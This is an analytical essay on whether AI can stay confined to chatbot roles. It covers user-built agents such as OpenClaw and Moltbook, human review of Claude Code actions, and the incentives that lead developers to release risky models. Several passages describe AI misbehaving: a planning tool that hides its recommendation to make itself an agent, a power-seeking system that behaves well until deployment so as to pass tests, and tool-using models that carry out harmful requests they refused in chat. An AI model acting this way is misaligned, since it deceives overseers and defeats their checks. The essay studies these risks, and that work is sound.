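For many practical purposes, the gap between open and closed models is already small. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agentic tasks as the closed models that made Anthropic's fortune. On SWE-bench, GLM 5.3 came within 1.6 points of Claude Opus 5 at about a quarter of the cost per task. Epoch AI also found that GLM 5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The largest open models still need expensive servers, which limits who can run them. But in 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less.

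### What users built for themselves

OpenClaw shows how quickly people will build and adopt agents when the components are available. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025. It is free software that runs continuously on a user's computer, takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps and passes them to a language model. It had gone viral by the end of January, according to *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together* (Ma, 2026).

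On 28 January the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site on which only agents were supposed to post. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), an agent joined when its user installed a file telling the agent to fetch instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow them. The agent would then check the site, perhaps write something, and wait for the next round. This is the same loop with a timer added, so nobody had to prompt each visit. Whoever controlled the server could also change the instructions for every active agent within about half an hour.

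Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours, but that number is weak evidence of how many agents were running. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz traced the accounts to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each, and that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. The posts also didn't show that the agents had developed aims of their own. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the manifestos and life stories that filled the site came from users' prompts or from the descriptions users had written in their agents' memory files.

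OpenClaw's security problems were real, though. Information Age's *From Clawdbot to Moltbook* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an Australian security researcher, found hundreds of OpenClaw control servers exposed to the public. At least two had no password or other check, and he could read months of one user's conversations.

These users were mostly enthusiasts who wanted help with their chores, and they accepted risks that a cautious company would have avoided. Even so, OpenAI hired Steinberger in February and Meta bought Moltbook in March, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026). InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) describes a major update that made installation easier, so future users will need even less skill.

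### Would a tool recommend its own conversion?

In all these cases a person decided to build the agent. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that the idea of building an agent might first come from a planning tool. Suppose a user asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which is fast, clever and perhaps able to improve itself. Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan will therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

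In Karnofsky's formula, for example, one possible action might be "run this program in a loop until the goal is met". If the tool predicts that this would score best, it will report that action.

Armstrong adds that the plan needn't be so explicit. It might be a complicated scheme that produces an agent as a side effect, or it might have people consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends. Depending on its preferences, the tool might hide this part of the plan.

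Readers objected that the argument assumes the agency it is supposed to explain. One wrote that a tool does nothing by default, and that if someone tells it to do a limited task and stop, creating an agent that carries on would break the instruction. Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. The reply was that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop limits what the tool does, but not what the plan contains.

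Both sides are partly right. A tool can recommend its own conversion into an agent without wanting anything, if it searches a wide enough range of plans and scores them without penalizing the creation of agents. But it has no reason to hide that recommendation unless it cares what happens after it answers, and a system that cares about that is already an agent in the relevant sense. Armstrong's title and his discussion of motivation don't clearly separate recommending the conversion from hiding the recommendation.

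"Almost any goal" is also too strong. Google Maps searches only for routes, so it can't recommend anything else, and many requests need a single answer and no further action. When a tool openly recommends making it more of an agent, the user can refuse. But plenty of users wouldn't, since the suggestion to automate a tedious job is often good advice. One reader asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea, and OpenClaw's users took those steps without being deceived.

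### Planning ability in reserve

People who worried about AI agents used to expect the first ones to be poor planners, which would give society some practice with weak agents before it had to deal with strong ones. Chatbots could change that order, because they can become good at planning and forecasting without pursuing goals of their own. A later agent wouldn't have to be a good planner, since it could ask a chatbot. On this view, each improvement in chat models adds to a *planning overhang*, a store of ability that agents can draw on all at once.

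Some improvements to chatbots might help a hostile agent more than they help people. If a chatbot goes from slightly below human level at planning to human level, people gain little, because they could already plan that well. A future agent that couldn't plan that well on its own would gain a lot from using the chatbot. One proposed response is to develop agents sooner and slow down work on chatbots that plan, so that the first agents have less capable chatbots to use.

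That response is weak now. Leading developers train the same models to converse and to act, and agents have publicly improved from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of many hours. People got practice with weak agents, though they didn't always use it well. The argument also leaves out the benefits of a good planner, including help in defending themselves.

The overhang could return if a chat-only rule worked, because models would keep improving for years while nobody learned from the mistakes of weaker agents. If the rule then lapsed, or if someone stole a model's weights, a 100-line program could run the world's best planner in a loop that same day. How well it worked as an agent would depend largely on whether its developer had trained it for long tasks, so a rule that also restricted that training would leave a smaller overhang than one that only removed tools.

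## Is the chatbot a passing stage?

Restricting powerful AI to conversation would be much easier if conversation were all that developers and users wanted in the long run. Many people instead see the chatbot as a stage on the way to something else. They may mean that AI companies *intend* to move beyond chatbots, that they have already *begun* to, or that they *must*, because of economics or the technology itself. Each claim needs its own evidence. Companies can abandon a plan, and people can reverse a change that is well under way, so only the third claim would mean that a chat-only rule is bound to fail.

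### What the companies say they want

Soares and Yudkowsky write in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* that the leading AI companies are aiming for superintelligence, and that chatbots are only "a pit stop along the way". As evidence, they quote several company leaders. One wrote, "We love our current products, but we are here for the glorious future." Another thought that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026.

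These statements don't specify whether the superintelligence would act. A company could want a system that answers any question brilliantly and still expect people to act on the answers. Companies' statements about agents are more relevant. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him alongside Microsoft, which built its 2025 developer conference around the "age of AI agents", and Google, which was working on an agent that could learn a kind of task after a user had shown it once.

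Executives have reasons to exaggerate, since ambitious plans attract investors and staff. The computer scientist Cal Newport grew tired of such forecasts and decided, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, to judge AI by the effects of existing systems. But a company can be wrong about when it will reach a goal and still be sincere about pursuing it. The leading developers now train their models for long tasks and sell them as agents, which is better evidence of their intent than their public statements.

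### From a chat window to an agent

The first ChatGPT answered from what it had learned in training, and its users had to paste in anything else it needed. Over the next three years OpenAI added most of the features that a chat-only rule would forbid.

| Date | What OpenAI added | What ChatGPT could then do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Plugins, for a limited group at first | Send requests to other companies' services and read web pages |
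| July 2023 | Code execution, for paying subscribers | Write programs and run them in a sandbox on files the user supplied |
| February 2024 | Memory, as a small test | Carry details from one conversation to the next |
| October 2024 | Built-in web search, for paying subscribers first | Look things up in the course of an ordinary conversation |
| January 2025 | Operator, a separate product | Click and type in a web browser |
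| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Work through a long task on a virtual computer, using a browser, a terminal and the user's connected accounts |
| August 2025 | A ready-made link to Google Calendar | Consult the user's diary |

Anthropic and OpenAI were both following their users when they added calendar links. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, found that somebody had published an unofficial one on 5 December 2024, four months before Anthropic released Claude's in April 2025 and eight months before OpenAI released its own.

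People still type a request into a chat window and read a reply, and someone who only wants an explanation of compound interest may never notice the additions. But users and regulators can no longer tell from the chat window whether the system behind it only writes text.

### What people do with agents

Stein mainly studied what agents can do with the tools people connect to them. The study covers 177,436 tools that programmers published between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to other software. Stein separated tools for perception, such as web search, and tools for reasoning, such as data analysis, from tools for action, which change something outside the conversation, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring money.

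Stein used download counts to estimate use and found that action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of the total over those 16 months. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a whole browser or computer. Agents are also helping to build tools for other agents. The share of new tool packages built with AI help rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026.

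A download doesn't show that an agent used the tool, and software work accounts for 90 per cent of downloads. So the download data are good evidence of rapid change among programmers but weak evidence about everyone else. Most of the action tools support moderate-stakes work, such as editing documents, although Stein found fast growth in tools for financial transactions.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude took about ten actions per request on average, and sometimes over a hundred. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Experts at a task delegated more than beginners, with about twelve actions per request compared with five.

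The work was also spreading beyond programming. Writing and data analysis grew from about 10 to 20 per cent of sessions, while fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent. These figures rely on a language model's reading of each session, so they are approximate. They probably understate how much agents do alone, because they leave out agents that ran with nobody in the conversation, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

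In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport similarly reports that most of the 300-odd software developers he surveyed had moved from writing their own code to instructing agents. The move beyond chatbots has clearly begun in at least that profession.

### How closely do people check?

Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. If users had considered each request carefully, the agent would have been only a somewhat faster chatbot, because a person would still have decided on every action.

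Digital Watch reported in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* that Anthropic had examined millions of interactions to see what people did in practice. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions switched off approvals entirely in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with 750 or more. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for near-beginners. That makes sense, because people who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong, whereas those approving every step have little need to interrupt.

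Trust may not explain the whole increase. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts text from the study, notes that some users may have been changing a default setting to suit their tastes. Most turns were also short, with a median of 45 seconds. Only the longest turns grew much, with those in the top 0.1 per cent going from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

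By the summer, users were approving requests almost automatically. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests and started a quarter of their interactive sessions with the requests switched off. Nearly half of command-line users had written a standing rule to let some commands run without approval, and almost all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

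A 97 per cent approval rate could be reasonable, since most commands are harmless. To find out whether people noticed the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. Their attention also faded, with refusals falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated checker, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their refusals would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

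The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so people may well be more careful in ordinary use. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, its data from real use are consistent with the test results. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

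Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026, according to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*. By the summer, Anthropic staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company used it. In August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps. In about seven months, approving each step had gone from the normal way of using the product to something many customers would have to request. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

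People take more care over larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. But that care may fade too. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code. As people used the agents for longer, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and reviewers' comments fell by 22 per cent. The reviewers may have become complacent, or the code may have improved. An older experiment in a flight simulator is easier to interpret. People with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the problems it failed to warn them about, while people without the aid missed 3 per cent.

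### What a reviewer costs

Gwern argues that AIs confined to giving answers will lose out to agents for two reasons. The better known is that people are slow.

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. An AI does it in 1 minute, and a person then spends 10 minutes reviewing the result. The speedup is

$$\frac{60}{1+10}\approx 5.5$$

Without the review, the speedup would be 60. A faster AI makes almost no difference while the review remains, because even an instant AI would leave 10 minutes of reviewing, which limits the speedup to 6. This is Amdahl's law, which also limits how much AI research speeds up when coding gets faster. Running many agents at once doesn't remove this limit, since one reviewer can still approve only six tasks an hour.

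The incentive to drop the review therefore grows as the AI improves. If the AI and the review each take 10 minutes, dropping the review makes the whole task twice as fast. If the AI takes 1 minute, dropping the same review makes the task 11 times as fast, and if the AI takes 6 seconds, 101 times as fast.

A chat-only limit slows work more than a review does, because the person also has to carry out whatever the AI recommends. If that took another 20 minutes, the speedup in the example would fall from 5.5 times to 1.9 times.

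Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. As programs improved, the human players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and the person was making the team both slower and worse.

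Chess is an unusually favourable case, though, because the rules define what counts as winning and a lost game harms nobody. The simple calculation also leaves out the cost of errors. If the AI makes a serious error with probability $e$, each error takes $L$ minutes to put right, and a reviewer catches a share $c$ of them, then a review that takes $r$ minutes saves time overall when

$$c\,e\,L>r$$

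For example, if 2 per cent of tasks go wrong and each error takes ten hours to repair, repairs take an average of 12 minutes per task. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the errors saves 10.8 minutes per task, slightly more than the time a 10-minute review takes. If the AI's error rate falls to 1 per cent, the review saves only 5.4 minutes and is no longer worthwhile. If an error could wipe out a hospital's records, a review is worthwhile even when such errors are extremely rare.

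So the economic argument is strong for work that is quick, fairly reliable and easy to redo, and much weaker for work where a mistake is ruinous. But users will tend to count only their own losses, so a company deciding whether to keep its reviewers has little financial reason to consider a small risk to everyone else.

The measured gains are also much smaller than the elevenfold gain in the example. Among Anthropic's team and enterprise customers, people using auto mode completed about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). These users may have been more productive to begin with. Engineers at some of these firms still review the finished work, so auto mode removed only some of the human delay.

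### Does acting make an AI more intelligent?

Gwern's other argument, which he considers more important, is that agents will be better even at answering questions. If he is right, someone who wants only good advice still has a reason to prefer an agent.

The argument starts from the fact that an AI can learn far more from each example when it chooses the examples. Suppose there is an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1, and the AI can check whether any given number is above or below it. If it checks random numbers, it needs roughly a thousand of them to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth. If it always checks the midpoint of the remaining range, each answer halves that range, and ten checks are enough because $2^{10}=1{,}024$.

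On harder problems, a passive learner may never see a success. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so an AI that only studied them couldn't learn to grip anything, but one that tries its best guess and adjusts can work towards a successful grip. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, first learned to predict human players' moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

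Gwern finds that a system can make similar choices at every level, including which parts of a question to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, what to look up and which experiment to run next. He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent should do at least as well as a system that can't act. The agent can always decline to act, and it should do better whenever action helps.

Training results since 2024 have supported the claim about learning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a particularly clear example, in which it trained a language model by reinforcement learning without first giving it worked solutions to copy. The model's score on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

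But that model had no access to the outside world. Its "actions" were the words it wrote while working on a problem, and they made it much better at answering questions. A developer could release such a model for conversation only and keep nearly all of the benefit. The same goes for most of Gwern's list. Under a chat-only rule, a model can still concentrate on the right part of a question or think for longer, and a developer can still train it in simulated environments. The rule only stops the model from acting on the world once people are using it.

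Without tools, a model can't run a program to test its answer or look up this morning's news. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tested models that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Giving them additional software tools made most of them more accurate and reduced the number of steps they needed. This is only a partial test of Gwern's claim, because the models could already act without the extra tools, and the tasks consisted of operating a computer.

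Gwern partly acknowledges a gap in the trivial proof, which assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when not to act. The proof describes the best possible agent, which may be quite different from the ones companies sell. Real models often haven't had enough experience to learn this, at least where harm is concerned. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, models with tools carried out many of the harmful requests they had refused in conversation.

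Gwern was therefore largely right that trial and error produces more capable systems, but it doesn't follow that those systems have to act in the world when people use them. Someone who wants good answers can get them from a chatbot. But training by trial and error makes it easier for someone else to turn that chatbot into an agent.

### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the most prominent critics of the idea that control will inevitably pass from people to machines. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without becoming anything like a separate species.

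Their argument about speed starts from the difference between inventing a technology and reorganising work around it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. The large gains came from rearranging whole factories around portable power, which took about 40 years and required new training and labour laws. He expects AI to need decades of similar adaptation, and thinks this adaptation has hardly started even in software engineering.

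He adds that agents are still unreliable in ways that ordinary tests hide. An agent that scores 70 per cent might succeed every time on 70 per cent of tasks, and a company could then give it only those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30 per cent of the time on any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. His team measured reliability in models released over roughly two years and found that it had improved by only five or ten percentage points, while accuracy had risen sharply. For now, he says, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without people.

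The July figures don't cover the models released that autumn, so the gap may have narrowed since. But the figures help explain why companies often keep reviewers they could remove.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, make a related argument about the role of people. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and taking responsibility for what is delivered. They argue that AI has reduced the work of building but left the other two parts largely unchanged, citing a study of 100,000 developers in which agents increased the amount of code written eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent.

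Amdahl's law predicts roughly this. Narayanan puts building at about a third of the work. If that third became eight times faster and nothing else changed, total output would rise by 41 per cent. Gwern uses the same law to argue for removing people, but they disagree about what takes up the remaining time. Gwern thinks it is mostly delay. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of it is the job itself, because somebody has to work out what customers need and answer for the result. Anthropic's finding that people make 70 per cent of planning decisions fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, though it describes the present and is little evidence of how long this division of labour will last.

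They also address the objection that human control will prove too expensive. They say stories of badly supervised agents deleting company databases go viral because such behaviour is still unusual and shocking. Societies can also choose to keep people accountable through norms, liability law and regulation, even after AI can operate without human control.

The approval data suggest that the first half of that reply is too confident. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off, so light supervision isn't rare. Still, people who stop reading every command may check the finished product. In recorded sessions that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, only 44 per cent of the code written by agents survived into the version that users saved, though the volunteers who supplied those sessions may have been more careful than most. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that nobody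 has good data on whether poorly supervised use in high-stakes work is increasing.

Their more recent statements concede a lot about what agents can do. In May, a team including both of them examined Google's announcement that a group of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the prompt was thousands of lines long, so people had evidently made many of the decisions. But they accepted that agents can now work alone or nearly alone on certain kinds of task for very long periods. In an interview that Kling (2026) excerpts in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan said that AI will eventually do any task people can specify precisely enough. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify in advance, such as figuring out what to do next.

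According to *at a glance*, their list of essays, the pair published evidence in August from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), came out on 10 November. It announces a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society, and argues that people and institutions will limit the pace of change more than AI's abilities will. It also lists possible AI self-improvement among the things society needs evidence about. Narayanan had already said in July that the framework holds only until some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes the future unlike the past.

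That exception is important. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that effects may well arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't mean AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Gradual adoption is also less reassuring about catastrophe than about jobs. The average firm may take twenty years to reorganise, but one reckless developer or early adopter could do enormous damage long before then. Kapoor and Narayanan concede something similar about misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisations to adapt.

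Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of a tool includes AI that takes actions, and this is the part of their view that matters most for the future of the chatbot role. Narayanan compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the heavy lifting. Similarly, people would direct agents that edit files and run programs, and would decide what those agents may do. That would keep AI under human control without keeping it in a chatbot role, and a rule that allowed only conversation would forbid most of it.

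### Do companies have to move on?

The evidence supports the claim that companies intend to move beyond chatbots and have begun to do so. The evidence that they have begun is strongest in programming, where agents have become an ordinary way to work. It is weaker elsewhere, although Anthropic's decision to bring auto mode to most of its apps suggests that other users will soon use agents too.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that companies must move beyond chatbots. Plain conversation still works, the best training methods can produce excellent chatbots, and human review pays for itself where errors are costly enough. Gwern concedes that regulation or the fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue regardless. Narayanan treats the outcome as a political choice. He says a future in which AI owns and runs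 companies would be dystopian even if the AI had good goals, and he wants people to start resisting it now.

The evidence does show a strong tendency among users to let models do more on their own. Users have connected models to their accounts before the companies did, stopped reading permission requests and delegated more as they gained experience. A chat-only rule would have to withstand that tendency every year, and people would give up more by following it as the models got faster and made fewer mistakes.

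## Why do developers and governments release systems they could hold back?

Users can hand more work to a model only after somebody has released it. The companies and governments that control releases often suspect that a system is dangerous. In one case, a developer said a week before putting a model on sale that the necessary safeguards didn't exist. Ordinary incentives can lead companies and governments to release such systems even if they are neither foolish nor wicked.

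### Who gains and who pays

Carlsmith imagines a company or government that has finished building an AI system and can deploy it, test it further, retrain it or scrap it. He supposes that the system would seek power in unintended ways once deployed, and asks why anyone would choose to deploy it.

Decision-makers may not know that a system is dangerous. Their judgment depends on how hard they looked, how good their tests are, how closely real use resembles the tests, and whether the system misled them. They also consider the benefits of release, including profit, power, prestige, the thrill of discovery and the chance to cure diseases. They may want to keep up with a competitor, or to stop someone else from deploying a similar system first. They weigh these against the consequences of failure, such as lawsuits, lost customers and harm to themselves or others. Carlsmith notes that the crashes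 of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft cost the company about $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

A much simplified version of the decision is to deploy when

$$(1-q)\,B > q\,C$$

where $q$ is the probability of disaster as the developer sees it, $B$ is what the developer gains if all goes well, and $C$ is what it loses if not. The trouble is that $C$ covers only the developer's own losses. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. That is roughly the most its shareholders could lose, however much damage a model did.

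Suppose a company of that size expects to gain $50 billion from a release and sees a 1 per cent chance of disaster. Its expected loss is about $10 billion, so it releases. If the disaster would cost the world $20 trillion, the expected loss to everyone is $200 billion, which outweighs the benefit even if the public would gain twice as much as the company. These figures are invented to illustrate a real gap between private and public losses. Carlsmith compares this gap to carbon emissions, which mostly harm people other than the emitter.

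Unlike the harm from emissions, an AI catastrophe could quickly kill the people who caused it, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful. But any single release might add only a little to the total risk, and people have often risked their lives for glory, a cause or a military victory.

Carlsmith identifies four things that make a bad decision to release a system more likely. The first and most familiar is competition combined with costs that fall on others, since rivals can get ahead while a developer spends time on safety. The second is the number of developers, because some will be overconfident, fond of risk or beyond the reach of regulators. Third, he expects usefulness to mislead people. Nobody knowingly sells a cleaning robot that kills cats, so the dangerous systems that reach the market will be those that did well in testing. Fourth, a system that seeks more influence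 has a reason to behave well until it is deployed, which would make the tests less informative when they matter most.

He uses a thought experiment about chimpanzees to show how a system's usefulness creates pressure to release it. Scientists have engineered a group of chimpanzees to be much cleverer than people, and keep them in a laboratory, where they solve problems in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees don't care about helping humans, and would seize power if that got them more food. But they can design vaccines, cure cancer and write winning election strategies. When a pandemic starts, there is enormous pressure to ask them for a vaccine. A candidate who refuses their advice loses to one who takes it. As people consult them about more things, the chimpanzees get opportunities they never had in the laboratory.

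At first the chimpanzees' role is much like a chatbot's, since they produce designs and people carry them out. This suggests that the pressure begins with using them for advice and then extends to giving them other roles. But in the example, everyone already knows how useful the chimpanzees are, and it doesn't show how society would weigh that usefulness against a danger it took seriously.

Carlsmith doubts that early failures, which he calls warning shots, would be enough to stop people. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet emissions remain a problem. The test incidents of summer 2026 look like warning shots, and OpenAI did pause some training after them. But by November both OpenAI and Anthropic had released more capable models. Both had also improved their monitoring, so they may not have ignored the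 warning, but it delayed them by months at most.

### One release can be enough

As with Carlsmith's fourth premise, small risks add up when there are many developers. If each of $n$ developers has an independent chance $p$ of releasing a dangerous system, the chance of at least one release is $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 5 per cent, this chance is 40 per cent for ten developers and 64 per cent for twenty. The risk also grows over time, so ten developers who each run a 5 per cent risk every year have a 92 per cent chance of at least one dangerous release within five years.

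Real developers don't decide independently, and this can matter more than how many there are. Suppose all ten rely on the same safety test. There is a 10 per cent chance that the test wrongly clears the system, in which case each developer has a 50 per cent chance of releasing it. Otherwise, nobody releases it. Each developer's overall chance of releasing is still 5 per cent, but the chance of at least one release falls from 40 to 10 per cent. But when the test fails, about five developers release at once.

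Competition links developers' decisions in a worse way. If the other nine always follow the first to release, the chance of a first release stays at 40 per cent, but the average number of releases rises from 0.5 to 4. If developers also hurry because they expect a rival to release, $p$ rises too.

Good intentions don't remove the problem. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, where any one of them can take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is optimal, because it only takes one person who is too optimistic about the result.

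For example, suppose releasing a model would do one unit of net harm. Each developer makes an honest estimate of the effect, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is also one unit, and releases the model if it estimates a net benefit. A lone developer has an 84 per cent chance of correctly holding back. With $n$ developers, the chance that at least one wrongly releases the model is about $1-0.84^n$, or 58 per cent for five developers and 82 per cent for ten.

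Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people in this position from acting alone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares their situation to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding lower, and a developer could similarly treat its rivals' restraint as evidence that its own estimate is too optimistic. But this evidence is often missing, because outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is withholding a dangerous model or hasn't managed to build one.

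*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action usually does good. That may be true of whistleblowers and dissenting scientists, who often have to act against the majority and whose mistakes others can usually correct. But the argument is a poor defence of irreversible steps, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights.

The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of several bodies can block a release, the most pessimistic one decides, and the public may lose a useful system because one official misjudged it.

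### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how developers respond to one another when $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c-s$ finishes first. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

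A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e=0$ the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens $1/n$ of the time, at a cost of $\varepsilon/n$. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, at

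$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. With $\mu=1$ and full enmity, two teams run a 50 per cent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 per cent risk. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five.

So danger rises with the number of rivals and with how much they dislike losing to each other, as most people would expect. The effect of information is more surprising. The table shows it for two teams at full enmity, with $\mu=2$ so that skill counts for more.

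| What each team knows | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety, and a leader that can see a close rival cuts its precautions just enough to stay ahead. Public leaderboards that rank AI models every week may therefore do some harm. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement would need. And when enmity between teams and the importance of skill are both low, it can be safer for all the teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

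The model leaves out a lot by assuming that only one team can win, that safety work always slows a team down, and that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Real AI companies sell competing products side by side, and a bank may pay more for an AI system it can trust. Carlsmith makes a similar objection to abstract models in general, pointing out that drug companies also compete to be first but haven't raced to the bottom on safety.

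Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident than that. *If Anyone Builds It* says developers "won't" just keep AI in a box. It argues that if one company did, an AI from a more reckless company would control the future. There have now been enough cases of restraint to check this argument.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full version because it worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

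By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it had found no strong evidence of misuse, which made release look safer. Two graduate students had also published their own copy of the full model that August, which left little reason to keep waiting. Commercial pressure probably had little influence on the decision, since OpenAI gave the model away.

GPT-2 is weak evidence about today's release decisions because OpenAI gave up so little by holding it back. GPT-3 may be more instructive. OpenAI never published its weights and only sold access to the model. That restriction lasted, and it was also good for OpenAI's business.

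### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic had much more to lose by restricting Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Axios reports that in later testing Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows.

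Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers found them. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

The limited release was always meant to be temporary. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, predicts that many other companies will have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without protection. It also announces access for about 150 more organisations. The company wrote that a general release would need very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed.

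One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic said its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

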